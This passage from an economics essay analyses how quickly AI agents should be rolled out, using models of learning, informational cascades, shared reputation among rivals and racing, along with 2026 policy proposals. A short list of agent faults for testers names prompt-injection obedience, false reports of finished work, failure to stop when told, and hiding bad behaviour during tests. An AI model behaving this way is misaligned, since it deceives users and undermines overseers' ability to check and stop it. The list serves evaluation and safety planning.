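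Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which was meant to reveal risks before wider deployment. They recall that when they first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that firms would do this. The example shows that a developer can choose to test, but not whether the test was the right size.

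The main weakness of this model is its assumption that a developer can withdraw a product and leave no harm behind. If release is irreversible, the test results are useless because nobody can act on them, and the regulator can only allow or forbid the product at the start. An agent falls between these extremes, because the developer can switch it off but cannot recall a private email it has sent.

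### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by holding it at the same scale while time passes. Some side effects appear only after many people have used the technology for a long time, so discovering them requires both. New evidence can also change how old evidence should be read, as when an oddity from a small pilot turns out to have been the first sign of a serious fault.

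The regulator in this model has two disadvantages. The firm may know more than the regulator, and the firm favors the technology more than society does because it captures an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may have spread by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the firm can do as it likes and pays no tax or penalty. The regulator sets the cap by working out what it would do if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. For example, it might cap an agent at 5,000 users in January and raise the cap to 50,000 in April only if the evidence is good.

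The speed limit is robust, meaning that it gives society the best guaranteed outcome whatever the firm knows and however keen it is to expand. No rule can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator's own choice, because the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't. The speed limit always does at least as well as that choice. If the firm expands to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops at 20,000 users when it could have 50,000, it must see some advantage in holding back. Because the firm is keener to expand than society is, any reason strong enough to stop the firm would be strong enough for society too.

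The speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to abandon it halfway. It involves no payments to renegotiate, and the cap is always the one the regulator would choose on the latest evidence. A rule that paid firms a bonus for expanding close to the cap would lack this property. Once a firm had started to expand, the regulator would do better to cancel the bonus so that the firm would feel free to stop if it had private doubts. A firm that expected the regulator to do this might also change its behaviour to influence the new rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit is the only robust rule that is time-consistent, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

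In an extension of the model, time also lets people repair the technology or prepare for its harms, which is harder once it has spread widely. This makes a slow start more valuable than it would be if time only allowed learning.

The model's greatest limitation for agents is its assumption that deployment can never be scaled back. A company that can withdraw its agent within hours risks less by expanding than the model implies. The paper also has no numerical example, and it leaves open where the speed limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Speed limits can only slow a company down, so they make no difference if it is so afraid of scandal that it withholds a useful agent.

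### When the bad news itself destroys trust

None of these four models is about trust. In all of them, discovering a harm is useful, and the only downside is the harm itself. With a consumer agent, the discovery may come through a news story that also discourages people from using the repaired version.

A small addition to Gans's example shows how much this can matter. At a 35% chance of harm, full reversible adoption was worth about 0.19, or 0.185 before rounding. Suppose the company could later offer a safe replacement worth V = 5, whether or not it releases the present agent, and that a public failure would destroy a share L of that value. Releasing the agent now is then worth

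0.185 − 0.35 × L × 5 = 0.185 − 1.75L.

This is negative when L exceeds about 0.11. At the provisional L of 0.28, the company would lose about 0.31 by releasing an agent that should be released to everyone under the original model.

Withdrawing the agent would not restore this value. *AI Debris* (2026), a research note on failed AI systems, makes the same point about an organisation's credibility. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) warns that a pilot that fails or causes harm can make wider adoption difficult or impossible. Neither gives a figure for how often this happens.

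Who finds a fault also matters. A tester who discovers that an agent leaks private files will report it to the company, but a customer may make it public. Even slow and expensive testing can therefore be worthwhile for faults that customers would otherwise find quickly.

If a fault can be found only through use, waiting longer just postpones the loss of trust. The company is better off starting with a few users who are well informed about the risks and easy to compensate. Its own employees are an obvious choice, although the break-in at Hugging Face showed that failures inside a company can also harm outsiders.

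The closest formal treatment of this problem, *Learning with Abandonment* (2018), predates AI agents. It considers an online platform that wants to learn how much each user will tolerate, for example how many newsletters. The platform can find a user's exact limit only by exceeding it, but the user then unsubscribes forever, so the information is useless for that user. When many users arrive over time, the platform can learn from those who leave and treat later arrivals better. In a variant with "soft" abandonment, an annoyed user stays with some probability, which resembles an L between 0 and 1.

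An agent's developer faces a similar problem when deciding how much the agent may spend without asking. The developer could raise the limit until customers leave, but one furious customer can put off thousands of others, so there may be few later customers to benefit from what the developer learns. Asking customers to set their own limits is less risky but imperfect, because people may not know how they would feel about an unwanted purchase until the agent makes one.

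### Sorting an agent's faults

Before choosing a pace, a company can list the faults it fears and ask how it would discover each one. Testing should find most of the following faults, so the company has little excuse for letting customers find them.

- Failures that have happened before, in this agent or a rival's. Testers can replay them.
- Breaking a spending limit or using an account without permission. Testers can set a limit and try many ways of getting the agent to exceed it.
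- Obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page. Testers can plant their own, though attackers will keep inventing new ones.
- False reports of finished work. Testers can compare what the agent reports with a log of what it did.
- Failing to stop when told to. Testers can time how long the agent takes to stop and check what it leaves half done.
- Any fault that occurs about once in 1,000 ordinary tasks. A realistic simulation of 10,000 tasks will almost certainly trigger it.

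Other faults are likely to appear only in real use. More months in the laboratory will do little to reveal them.

- Very rare faults, especially those that depend on an unusual combination of accounts, settings and requests that no tester thought to try.
- Misunderstandings with customers who are less experienced than the testers.
- Declining supervision, as with Claude Code's experienced users.
- Other people's responses. Shops may redesign their pages to steer agents towards expensive products, and fraudsters may start to target them.
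- Bad behaviour that a model hides when it can tell that it is being tested.
- Slow damage, such as small bookkeeping errors that nobody notices until the tax return is due. Adding more users will not bring this forward, so the company needs to keep a small group of users for long enough to see it.
- The public's reaction to a failure. A company can survey people about an imaginary leak of their private messages, but it will learn how many of them leave, and how many come back, only after a real one.

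## How users learn from one another's experience

Most people will decide whether to use an agent based on what their colleagues chose, what they read in the news and how their own first attempts went, without seeing its test results. Even if everyone reasons sensibly, people can reject a good agent, because a few early disappointments can stop them from using it enough to find out that it is good.

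### How two refusals can decide for everyone

An informational cascade starts when people do best to copy earlier choices, whatever their own information suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes this problem, as does a model of herd behaviour that Abhijit Banerjee published independently the same year.

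Suppose the staff of an office decide one after another whether to adopt an agent, which is equally likely to be worth having or not. Each person first watches a private demonstration, which gives the right impression 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier colleagues decided, but not what their demonstrations showed. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The agent is in fact good, but Ana's demonstration goes badly and she declines. Ben's goes badly too, and he declines. Carla's goes well. She knows that Ana had a bad demonstration and that Ben probably did, since a good one would have left him tossing a coin. Two refusals in a row have a probability of 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 if the agent is good and 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595 if it is bad. With her own good impression added, the probability that the agent is good is

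(0.195 × 0.7) ÷ (0.195 × 0.7 + 0.595 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

This is below one half, so Carla declines as well. She would have declined whatever her demonstration showed, so David learns nothing from her refusal. He and everyone after him are in the same position as Carla was.

Ana and Ben both reject a good agent 19.5% of the time, and everyone after them then rejects it too. Another 21% of the time, they make opposite choices, which cancel out and leave Carla to start afresh. Over a long queue, the chance that everyone ends up rejecting a good agent is therefore 0.195 ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about 25%. The chance that everyone ends up using a bad agent is the same.

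The staff had enough information between them to avoid this. If 21 people had each decided before seeing anyone else's choice, the majority would have been wrong only 2.6% of the time.

Because a cascade depends on the impressions of so few people, a little public information can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate what happens in a queue of 1,000 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time. The chance of ending in the correct cascade is 81% if nobody publishes anything. It rises to 86% if an average of one extra impression becomes public, and to 98% if an average of ten do. They also describe a village in New Mexico where 60% of the growers had adopted a hybrid maize by 1947, two years after its introduction, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 only 3% still grew it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

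The model fits agents imperfectly because people share their results as well as their choices. If everyone in the office described their demonstrations, good impressions would accumulate and eventually reverse a mistaken run of refusals. But this correction depends on each person seeing a demonstration before deciding. Much of what matters about an agent shows up only in use, and once people stop using it, they have nothing new to report.

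### Why bad impressions last

A similar problem affects people who learn only from their own experience. They return to what went well and avoid what went badly, so they discover mistaken good impressions but not mistaken bad ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

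Suppose an agent handles 90% of tasks well, and people would be glad to use it if it handled more than 75% well. If they quit when either of their first two tasks goes wrong, 19% of them (1 − 0.9²) will leave wrongly believing the agent is not good enough, and they will never discover their mistake. Another agent handles only 60% of tasks well. Its first two tasks will go well for 36% of users, who will wrongly believe it is good enough, but most of them will soon notice how often it fails because they keep using it.

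*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, by Denrell, showed that someone who merely cuts back has the same problem in a milder form. After a wrong booking, a customer who lets the agent search for flights but not buy them will learn very little about whether it can now buy one correctly. This also limits what a repair can achieve, because if a company fixes a fault in March, the customers who left in February will not experience the improvement, and their opinion of the agent will not change.

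### Waiting for someone else to go first

People who have never tried an agent may also wait for others to take the risk. Suppose a trial would cost one of ten small firms 3 units in staff time and likely mishaps, and the result would be worth 2 units to each of the ten. The trial would be worth 20 units in total, but no firm will spend 3 to gain 2.

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models this problem as a game in which several players each choose between a safe option and a risky one that may pay off after an unpredictable wait. When the players base their choices on their shared belief about the risky option, free-riding always leads them to experiment too little. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) describes an effect that can work in the other direction, called the encouragement effect. A pioneer will experiment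 more if good results might bring other people back to the technology and the pioneer would benefit from what they then do. A firm that wants its suppliers to accept agents has this reason to go first, but an ordinary household does not.

*Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners* (Frick and Ishii, 2024) extends the idea to a large population. A product is worth +1 to each user if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and adoption is irreversible. In one version of the model, news arrives only as breakdowns, which are public failures that prove the product is bad. The longer people go without seeing one, the more confident they become that the product is good.

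Let p be the current probability that the product is good, r the yearly discount rate, n the number of people adopting per year and λ the chance that any one user of a bad product causes a public breakdown. Adopting now is worth 2p − 1 on average, so a year's delay costs r(2p − 1). What people gain by waiting is the chance of seeing a breakdown in time to avoid a loss of 1, which is (1 − p)λn per year. If nobody adopted there would be nothing to wait for, and if everybody did it would pay to hang back and watch. Adoption therefore settles at the level where the cost and the benefit of waiting are equal:

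n = r(2p − 1) ÷ [λ(1 − p)].

The table uses a discount rate of 10%.

| Probability that the product is good | Adopters per year if 1 in 1,000 users of a bad product causes a public breakdown | If 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 300 | 30 |
| 90% | 800 | 80 |
| 95% | 1,800 | 180 |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as confidence grows, then slows again when few people are left to adopt. This gives the S-shaped curve researchers have found for many innovations, without assuming that some people are bolder than others.

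In the other version, news arrives only as breakthroughs, which prove that the product is good. Someone already willing to adopt has no reason to wait, because good news would not change the decision. Everyone therefore adopts at the first opportunity until a lack of breakthroughs makes them too pessimistic. Adoption then stops unless a breakthrough restarts it. The adoption curve rises fastest at the beginning. Frick and Ishii suggest that films and games may spread this way, and that people watch new surgical procedures for breakdowns instead.

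Some field evidence suggests that people wait to see how others fare before trying something new. Frick and Ishii cite a study in Mozambique which found that farmers who knew many adopters of a new crop could be less likely to adopt it early. In India, rice farmers experimented more with new varieties than wheat farmers did. Rice plots differed more from one another, so a neighbour's harvest was a poorer guide.

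News about agents is probably mostly about failures, since an emptied bank account is more newsworthy than a thousand correct refunds. Yet the people rushing to open accounts for Meta's Muse do not seem to be waiting to see what happens to others. One likely reason is that opening an account is easy to reverse, whereas adoption in the model is final. Users may be more cautious later, when they decide whether to let the agent spend money.

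### Malaria treatment in Tanzania

Field studies can test whether people learn from earlier users' results. In 2003, clinics in Rufiji, a rural district of Tanzania, began offering a new and much more effective malaria drug. They gave it to everyone who came in with a fever, including many patients without malaria.

Adhvaryu (2011), in *Learning, Misallocation, and Technology Adoption*, argues that these misdiagnoses hid the drug's benefits. Suppose, for example, that the old treatment quickly cures half of malaria cases, the new one quickly cures all of them, and 60% of other fevers clear up quickly whatever the patient takes. In a village where malaria causes 80% of fevers, 92% of patients recover quickly on the new drug and 52% on the old one, so neighbours can see a gap of 40 percentage points. Where malaria causes only 20% of fevers, the figures are 68% and 58%, so the visible gap is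 only 10 points even though the drug is just as effective.

Adhvaryu used household surveys from before and after the drug's introduction, in Rufiji and in two neighbouring districts that did not get it. The surveys covered about 50,000 people, of whom 5,826 had recently had a fever. Adhvaryu counted anyone in Rufiji who went to a clinic with a fever as adopting the drug. Clinic patients tend to be sicker than other people with fevers. Even before the new drug arrived, they were ill for about four days and the others for about three. Comparing recovery times directly would therefore have been misleading, so Adhvaryu compared how the relationship between neighbours' recoveries and later clinic visits changed in Rufiji and in the other districts.

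When earlier adopters' illnesses were a day shorter relative to non-adopters', the next people to fall ill were 4.8 percentage points more likely to choose a clinic. The increase was 7.4 points in villages with little misdiagnosis and 2.5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in villages with a lot of it. Adoption was also about 16 points lower where misdiagnosis was common. Not all of that gap comes from slower learning, because a malaria drug is less useful to people whose fevers usually have another cause.

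In the 2011 draft, Adhvaryu inferred misdiagnosis from how common malaria was in each village, so other differences between the villages could have affected the results. Adhvaryu (2014) used blood tests from individual patients for the published version and again found that people learned and adopted more when fewer of those around them had been misdiagnosed.

Users face the same difficulty when a company offers an agent for every kind of task. If the agent is excellent at arranging travel but poor at preparing tax returns, a newcomer who hears that it "works about half the time" will not learn that it can reliably book a trip.

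### Fertiliser and seed in Uganda

Ugandan farmers have a harder problem, because they can learn little from their own harvests. For *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017) sent undercover shoppers to 129 local shops, where they bought 369 samples of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser. On average the samples contained 31% less nitrogen than they should have, and none fully met the standard. Prices hardly varied, so farmers could not use them to judge quality. The researchers also grew maize on 450 experimental plots with different combinations of seed and fertiliser. The hybrid seed from local shops performed like an equal mix of real hybrid seed and farmers' ordinary seed.

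A farmer who bought both products locally could expect an average return of 6.5%, compared with 83.6% for genuine products. Many farmers therefore had good reason to refuse what the shops sold, even though the technology itself was excellent.

Harvests also depend on rain, soil and pests. Bold and colleagues used the yields from their plots to simulate farmers who experiment on small plots and update their beliefs correctly. These farmers would soon notice very diluted fertiliser, which may explain why only 4% of the samples had lost more than half their nitrogen. With the moderate dilution typical of the shops, most still could not be confident after several seasons that anything was wrong. An honest shop would therefore gain little, because customers would take years to notice that its fertiliser was better.

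Users can also wrongly distrust a good product. *Misperceived quality*, a study of fertiliser in Tanzania, found that the fertiliser met industry standards for nutrient content but farmers believed sellers had adulterated it. According to the University of Illinois' *Tanzania farmers distrust fertilizer quality, are less willing to pay for it*, more than 30% of the samples contained clumps, dirt or sticks. These did not affect how well the fertiliser worked, but farmers would pay less for fertiliser that contained them. They would pay more if someone verified the quality.

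Users may find it hard to trace small, slow errors to an agent. Someone whose savings grew a little less than expected may never find out whether the agent or the market was responsible. Clumsy wording is easier to notice, so an agent can lose trust it deserves even when its report is otherwise correct.

### Choosing the first users

Starting with a respected expert can make everyone else's decisions worse. In the office example, suppose Ana's impression is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Ben has slightly more reason to believe Ana than himself, so he copies her, and so does everyone after him. The whole office is then right 71% of the time, compared with about 75% when nobody was better informed. Starting with an expert helps only if she is right more than about 75% of the time. It would be safer to have several groups try the agent and reach their own conclusions before any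 of them hears what the others decided.

The malaria study suggests starting with people whose tasks suit the agent, so that its benefits are easy to see. But these early users also need to resemble the people who will use it next. Retired people may learn almost nothing from programmers' experience with an agent, even if other programmers learn a great deal from it, just as one rice farmer's harvest was a poor guide for another.

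### Publishing results and paying early users

A company that wants later users to learn from a pilot should publish how many tasks the agent attempted, how many went wrong and how badly. The number of accounts is much less informative, since many people may have signed up only because others had. An outside check would help, as it would with the Tanzanian fertiliser. But there is a case for waiting until the results are solid. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that releasing weak evidence before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because early users then rely less on their own impressions and others learn less from their choices.

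In Frick and Ishii's model, making breakdowns ten times more likely to reach the public cuts the number of adopters in the table to a tenth. The two changes cancel out, so people learn no faster during this phase and are no better off on average. This is a reason not to expect better reporting alone to speed up adoption. It is a weaker objection to publishing a pilot's results, because the company decides how many people take part, and they can't all wait for others to go first.

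Paying early users can solve the problem of the ten firms. A payment of slightly more than 1 would persuade one firm to run the trial, and the other nine would gain 18 between them. In *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, Dupas (2014) tested temporary subsidies for an improved bed net in a randomised experiment in Kenya. The subsidies increased long-run adoption, both because buyers gained experience with the net and because other people learned from them. Dupas found no sign that people who had paid the low price later refused to pay more.

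That result was for a product that was less trouble to use than the one it replaced. If an agent is more trouble than people expected, paying them to try it will spread the disappointment faster. A company should therefore subsidise an agent only once it has good reason to think most first experiences will be good, not to rescue one that people already dislike.

### Why a very small first stage teaches later users little

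Later users can take comfort from a quiet first stage only if a bad agent would probably have caused a public failure in it. In the breakdown version of Frick and Ishii's model, when all news comes from users, the probability that the product is good after m people have adopted it without a breakdown is

p = p₀ ÷ [p₀ + (1 − p₀) × e^(−λm)],

where p₀ is the starting probability. The table starts at 60%.

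| People in the first stage | If 1 in 1,000 users of a bad agent causes a public failure | If 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 62% |
| 5,000 | more than 99% | 71% |

A pilot in which 100 people use the agent without a serious failure should barely reduce everyone else's doubts. The company may know far more, because it can see failures that never become public. If one user in 1,000 suffers a serious failure but only a tenth of those failures reach the news, the middle column shows how fast the company learns and the right column shows how fast the public does. After 5,000 users without a serious failure, the company could be nearly certain that the agent is sound, while an outsider should still give it only a 71% chance. Publishing credible results would close most of that gap without exposing more people to the agent.

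### When experience outweighs reports

Other people's refusals are not very strong evidence, so a few good experiences can outweigh them. After Ana and Ben declined, David should have put the chance that the agent was good at 25%. One good demonstration would raise this to 43%, so he would still decline. Two independent ones would raise it to 64%, and three to 81%. A free trial lasting several tasks could therefore win over someone who would decline after a single demonstration.

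Repeated use can build trust even in an imperfect system, as it did in the robot and logistics studies. It could also make users less likely to blame all agents for one agent's failure, since a year of daily use gives someone better evidence about an agent than a news story about a different company's product does.

For rare and serious faults, however, other users' reports are usually a better guide than a user's own experience. Someone whose agent has completed 500 tasks without trouble has learned that it is useful, but has almost no evidence about whether it will send the family's medical records to the wrong address.

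## Rivals who share a reputation

A careful developer can test its agent for a year, start with a few thousand users and still lose customers because another company's agent emptied somebody's bank account. Experiments suggest that people spread blame this way, but they don't show how much it costs the other companies. Evidence from other industries gives some idea.

### What a scandal costs the innocent

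In 2008, Chinese dairy products, including infant formula, turned out to contain melamine, an industrial chemical that can cause kidney stones. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, used company-level export records and official inspection reports to measure the effect on exports. The export revenue of firms with contaminated products fell by 84% relative to the national trend. The export revenue of firms without contaminated products fell by about 54%, which is 64% as much.

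Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than firms nobody had inspected, perhaps because foreign buyers distrusted the inspectors or never saw the results. Innocent firms suffered less damage in countries where people knew more about who was involved. New firms suffered more than established ones, which is discouraging for AI agents because most of their makers are new. The 54% may overstate the effect of distrust alone, because many countries also banned Chinese dairy imports.

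Freedman, Kearney and Lederman found a similar spillover in the United States after a wave of toy recalls in 2007, many of them for lead paint. Sales of toys like the recalled ones suffered that Christmas, even for manufacturers that had recalled nothing.

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) treats a group's reputation as the sum of its members' reputations. Outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they also judge a member by what the group has done before. A group's past misconduct can therefore hurt newcomers long after the offenders have left.

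Some invented numbers show how. Suppose a careful developer has a 90% chance of keeping a clean public record and a careless one has a 60% chance. If customers start out believing that 80% of developers are careful, a clean record raises their confidence in a particular developer to 86%. If a scandal has cut the starting belief to 30%, the same clean record raises it only to

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%.

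Customers who want a developer that is probably careful will still refuse, so the developer gains nothing from its clean record and has less reason to keep paying for safety. Better information would change this. If a careless developer had only a 5% chance of appearing clean, a clean record would raise customers' confidence that the developer is careful from 30% to 89%.

### Why each firm releases too soon

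Suppose four equal firms share a market for agents that will later be worth 3,600, or 900 to each firm. One of them could release its agent a year early and earn an extra 60. Doing so would add 10 percentage points to the chance of a public failure that would destroy 20% of every firm's later value.

The firm expects to lose 0.10 × 0.20 × 900 = 18, so releasing early leaves it 42 better off. The four firms together expect to lose 0.10 × 0.20 × 3,600 = 72, so they are 12 worse off. The firm keeps all of the gain but bears only a quarter of the loss. It would therefore release early even if this added 33 percentage points to the chance of failure, although the group would be worse off with anything above about 8. A start-up with 2% of the market would bear only 2% of the loss and ignore the rest when deciding whether to release early.

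The other three firms can do the same calculation. If all four release early, each earns 60 and expects to lose 4 × 18 = 72, so each would be better off if everyone waited. Yet whatever the others do, each firm is 42 better off releasing early. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the leading AI laboratories in July. The result is worse if part of the 60 is business taken from rivals, because that part isn't a gain to the group.

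The example assumes a large category-wide loss. Under the provisional estimates of L, the conflict may not arise. In the earlier choice, a company with an L of 0.28 gained about 23 more by launching than by piloting. Suppose it has three rivals, each with a later value of 900, and a failure destroys a share C of that value. Launching instead of piloting then reduces the rivals' combined later value by about 470 × C on average. At the provisional 2%, they lose 9, so the four companies together still gain from the launch. They lose overall when C exceeds about 5%. At 12%, the upper guess, the rivals lose 56, and if blame spread as it did in the dairy scandal, they would lose 84.

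### The fear of coming second

A rival can also make waiting less valuable by taking the market first. In Pindyck's factory example, building at once was worth $300 and waiting a year was worth $386. If building now would keep a rival out, and the rival has more than a 22% chance of taking the market during the year, the firm should build now. Economists call this pre-emption. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) studies two firms that can each make an irreversible investment, and describes how they destroy value by rushing to win a temporary monopoly.

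Tan's model of the race to build far more powerful AI adds a disaster that would hurt both competitors equally. Let X be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, q the chance that the AI is safe, D each side's loss if it isn't, and S the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. Then

Leader = (1 − S) × q × X − (1 − q) × D − I

Follower = S × q × X − (1 − q) × D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a competitor compares them. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2S) × q × X is greater than I. With a cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety, a disaster loss of 200 and nothing for second place, a competitor will deploy if the prize exceeds 12.5. But deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 62.5, or 112.5 if we count both sides' losses. Doubling the disaster loss to 400 doesn't change the 12.5 threshold.

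Tan concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. The events of 2026 only partly support this. According to Axios, the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause its model training, and Altman said afterwards that the world might have to slow AI development to give society time to prepare. Yet companies kept releasing new consumer agents that autumn.

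I doubt the result applies to consumer agents without large changes. It assumes that if one competitor holds back, the other will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. The losses from a failed agent are also unequal. If the firm that failed lost 84 and its rival lost 54, the difference of 30 would not cancel and would discourage each firm from going first. Second place is also worth much more with consumer agents, because customers can switch. If the two firms split the prize equally, the pressure to be first disappears. Although Tan uses the language of real options, the model compares payoffs at the moment of deployment, and Tan leaves the value of waiting to later work.

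In the model, a firm may also go first because it thinks its AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. With a loss of 200 at stake, going first seems to prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20. That is twice the cost of deploying, so the firm would go first even if the prize were worthless. A careful developer could reason in the same way that it should launch a good agent before someone else's bad one ruins the market. Every developer can believe that its own agent is safer than its rivals', but most of them will be wrong.

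Competitors may take less risk if they can watch each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose development of a technology raises the risk of a disaster that would end both businesses. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes beyond a certain level of risk, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each firm learns this only after a long delay, or suspects that the other will never stop, they may race until the disaster happens. A shorter delay doesn't always help, because it can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

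### Standards, liability and limits

Common standards would prevent a developer from gaining customers by skipping tests, and some large developers support them. In June 2026, a leading developer proposed turning several state AI laws into a federal standard that would override state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic wanted state rules to remain unless Congress passed something at least as strict, Quartz (2026) reported. A shared standard prevents some failures, but the dairy firms' experience suggests that a certificate won't protect a company's sales unless customers trust whoever issued it.

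Liability would make the firm that fails pay for the damage to others. In the four-firm example, a failure costs the other three firms 540. If the firm that failed had to pay this, early release would cost it 54 more on average, which equals the expected loss to the others that it had been ignoring. However, 540 is more than half of its later value, and a start-up could not pay at all. Tan suggests that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. Anthropic's June framework instead included penalties tied to global revenue, which would rise with repeated violations. A company can afford a penalty that depends on its revenue, but a small company would pay little even if its failure frightened every firm's customers.

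Limits on release deal with pre-emption more directly. If a regulator caps every agent's users or permissions, a company that respects the cap doesn't lose its market to a rival. The adaptive speed limit is one way to set the cap. The regulator would have to apply the cap to foreign companies too, and could hardly apply it to agents that people run on their own computers.

Developers could also agree to go slowly. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined in. Amodei added that this would be very hard to enforce. An agreement about agents should be easier to check than one about training, because anyone with an account can see what an agent has permission to do. But competitors who agree to delay their products may break competition law unless a government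 allows it.

### The proposals of 2026

Most of the year's prominent proposals about pace concern the development of new models rather than the deployment of agents.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if that ever became necessary, and did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI's statement of support also placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

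The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

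The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The accord is still nonbinding (*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, Political Wire, 2026). Auditors could help customers tell careful developers from careless ones, but only if they publish enough for outsiders to judge. Because only six companies signed, the accord does little about a small company outside it whose agent could embarrass them all.

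In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced AI. The speed limits would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

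| Proposal | Development of models | Deployment of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Tools for slowing it if necessary | Not covered |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls and audits | Helps if auditors examine agents as well as models |
| Amodei's outline, November | Speed limits and pacing | Risk assessments and testing for released models |

The difference matters because either kind of limit can leave the other problem unsolved. If every company stopped training new models tomorrow, a company could still give an existing agent access to ten million bank accounts the day after. A cap on customers would not prevent failures during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Slower development would help agents indirectly by giving companies more time to find one model's faults before replacing it with another.

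### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Amodei's November plan of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Critics of the administration had similar worries. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump foolish for opposing regulation but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

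It is reasonable to worry that a rule could protect a large firm from competition without making anyone safer. A compliance cost of 20 is about 2% of later value for a firm worth 900, but 40% for a start-up worth 50.

But a large firm also has an honest reason to want its small rivals to be careful. In the four-firm example, it bears a quarter of any damage to the category, while a start-up worth 50 bears little more than 1%. We would expect a market leader to support regulation with either motive, so its support is little evidence of which one it has. Asking whom a rule would restrict is more useful. Expensive paperwork burdens small companies most, whereas a cap on users or permissions mostly restricts the companies with the most popular agents, including those asking for regulation.

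### When a rival's failure helps

A careful firm can also gain from a rival's failure. Boeing filled its jets after the Comet crashes, and Waymo kept expanding after Cruise's accident. Suppose each of four firms has 100 customers, and one firm's agent fails so badly that 28 of its customers leave for good. If half of them switch to the other three firms, each rival gains about 4.7 customers. If 2% of a rival's own customers then give up on agents altogether, it still has a net gain of about 2.7 customers, but if 12% give up, it has a net loss of about 7.

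Amodei argues that careful firms can also improve their rivals' behaviour through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic encourages new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies often become more interested in that practice. Amodei says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The account comes from an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible among laboratories that compete for the same few researchers. It is less likely to influence a small company that builds a shopping agent on someone else's model and never competes for those researchers.

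When people can quickly learn which firm failed and what it did differently, they are most likely to blame only that firm. This was easier with Cutter's polio vaccine, where the government could name one laboratory's batches, than with contaminated Chinese milk, where many firms bought from scattered suppliers.

A developer can prepare for a rival's failure by telling customers which model its agent uses, what the agent may do without approval and how often it has gone wrong. If the rival's agent failed because it could make payments without asking, a developer whose agent always asks can show why the same failure wouldn't happen to its customers. This won't reassure anyone if the fault was in a model that both agents use.

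## Choosing the stages of a rollout

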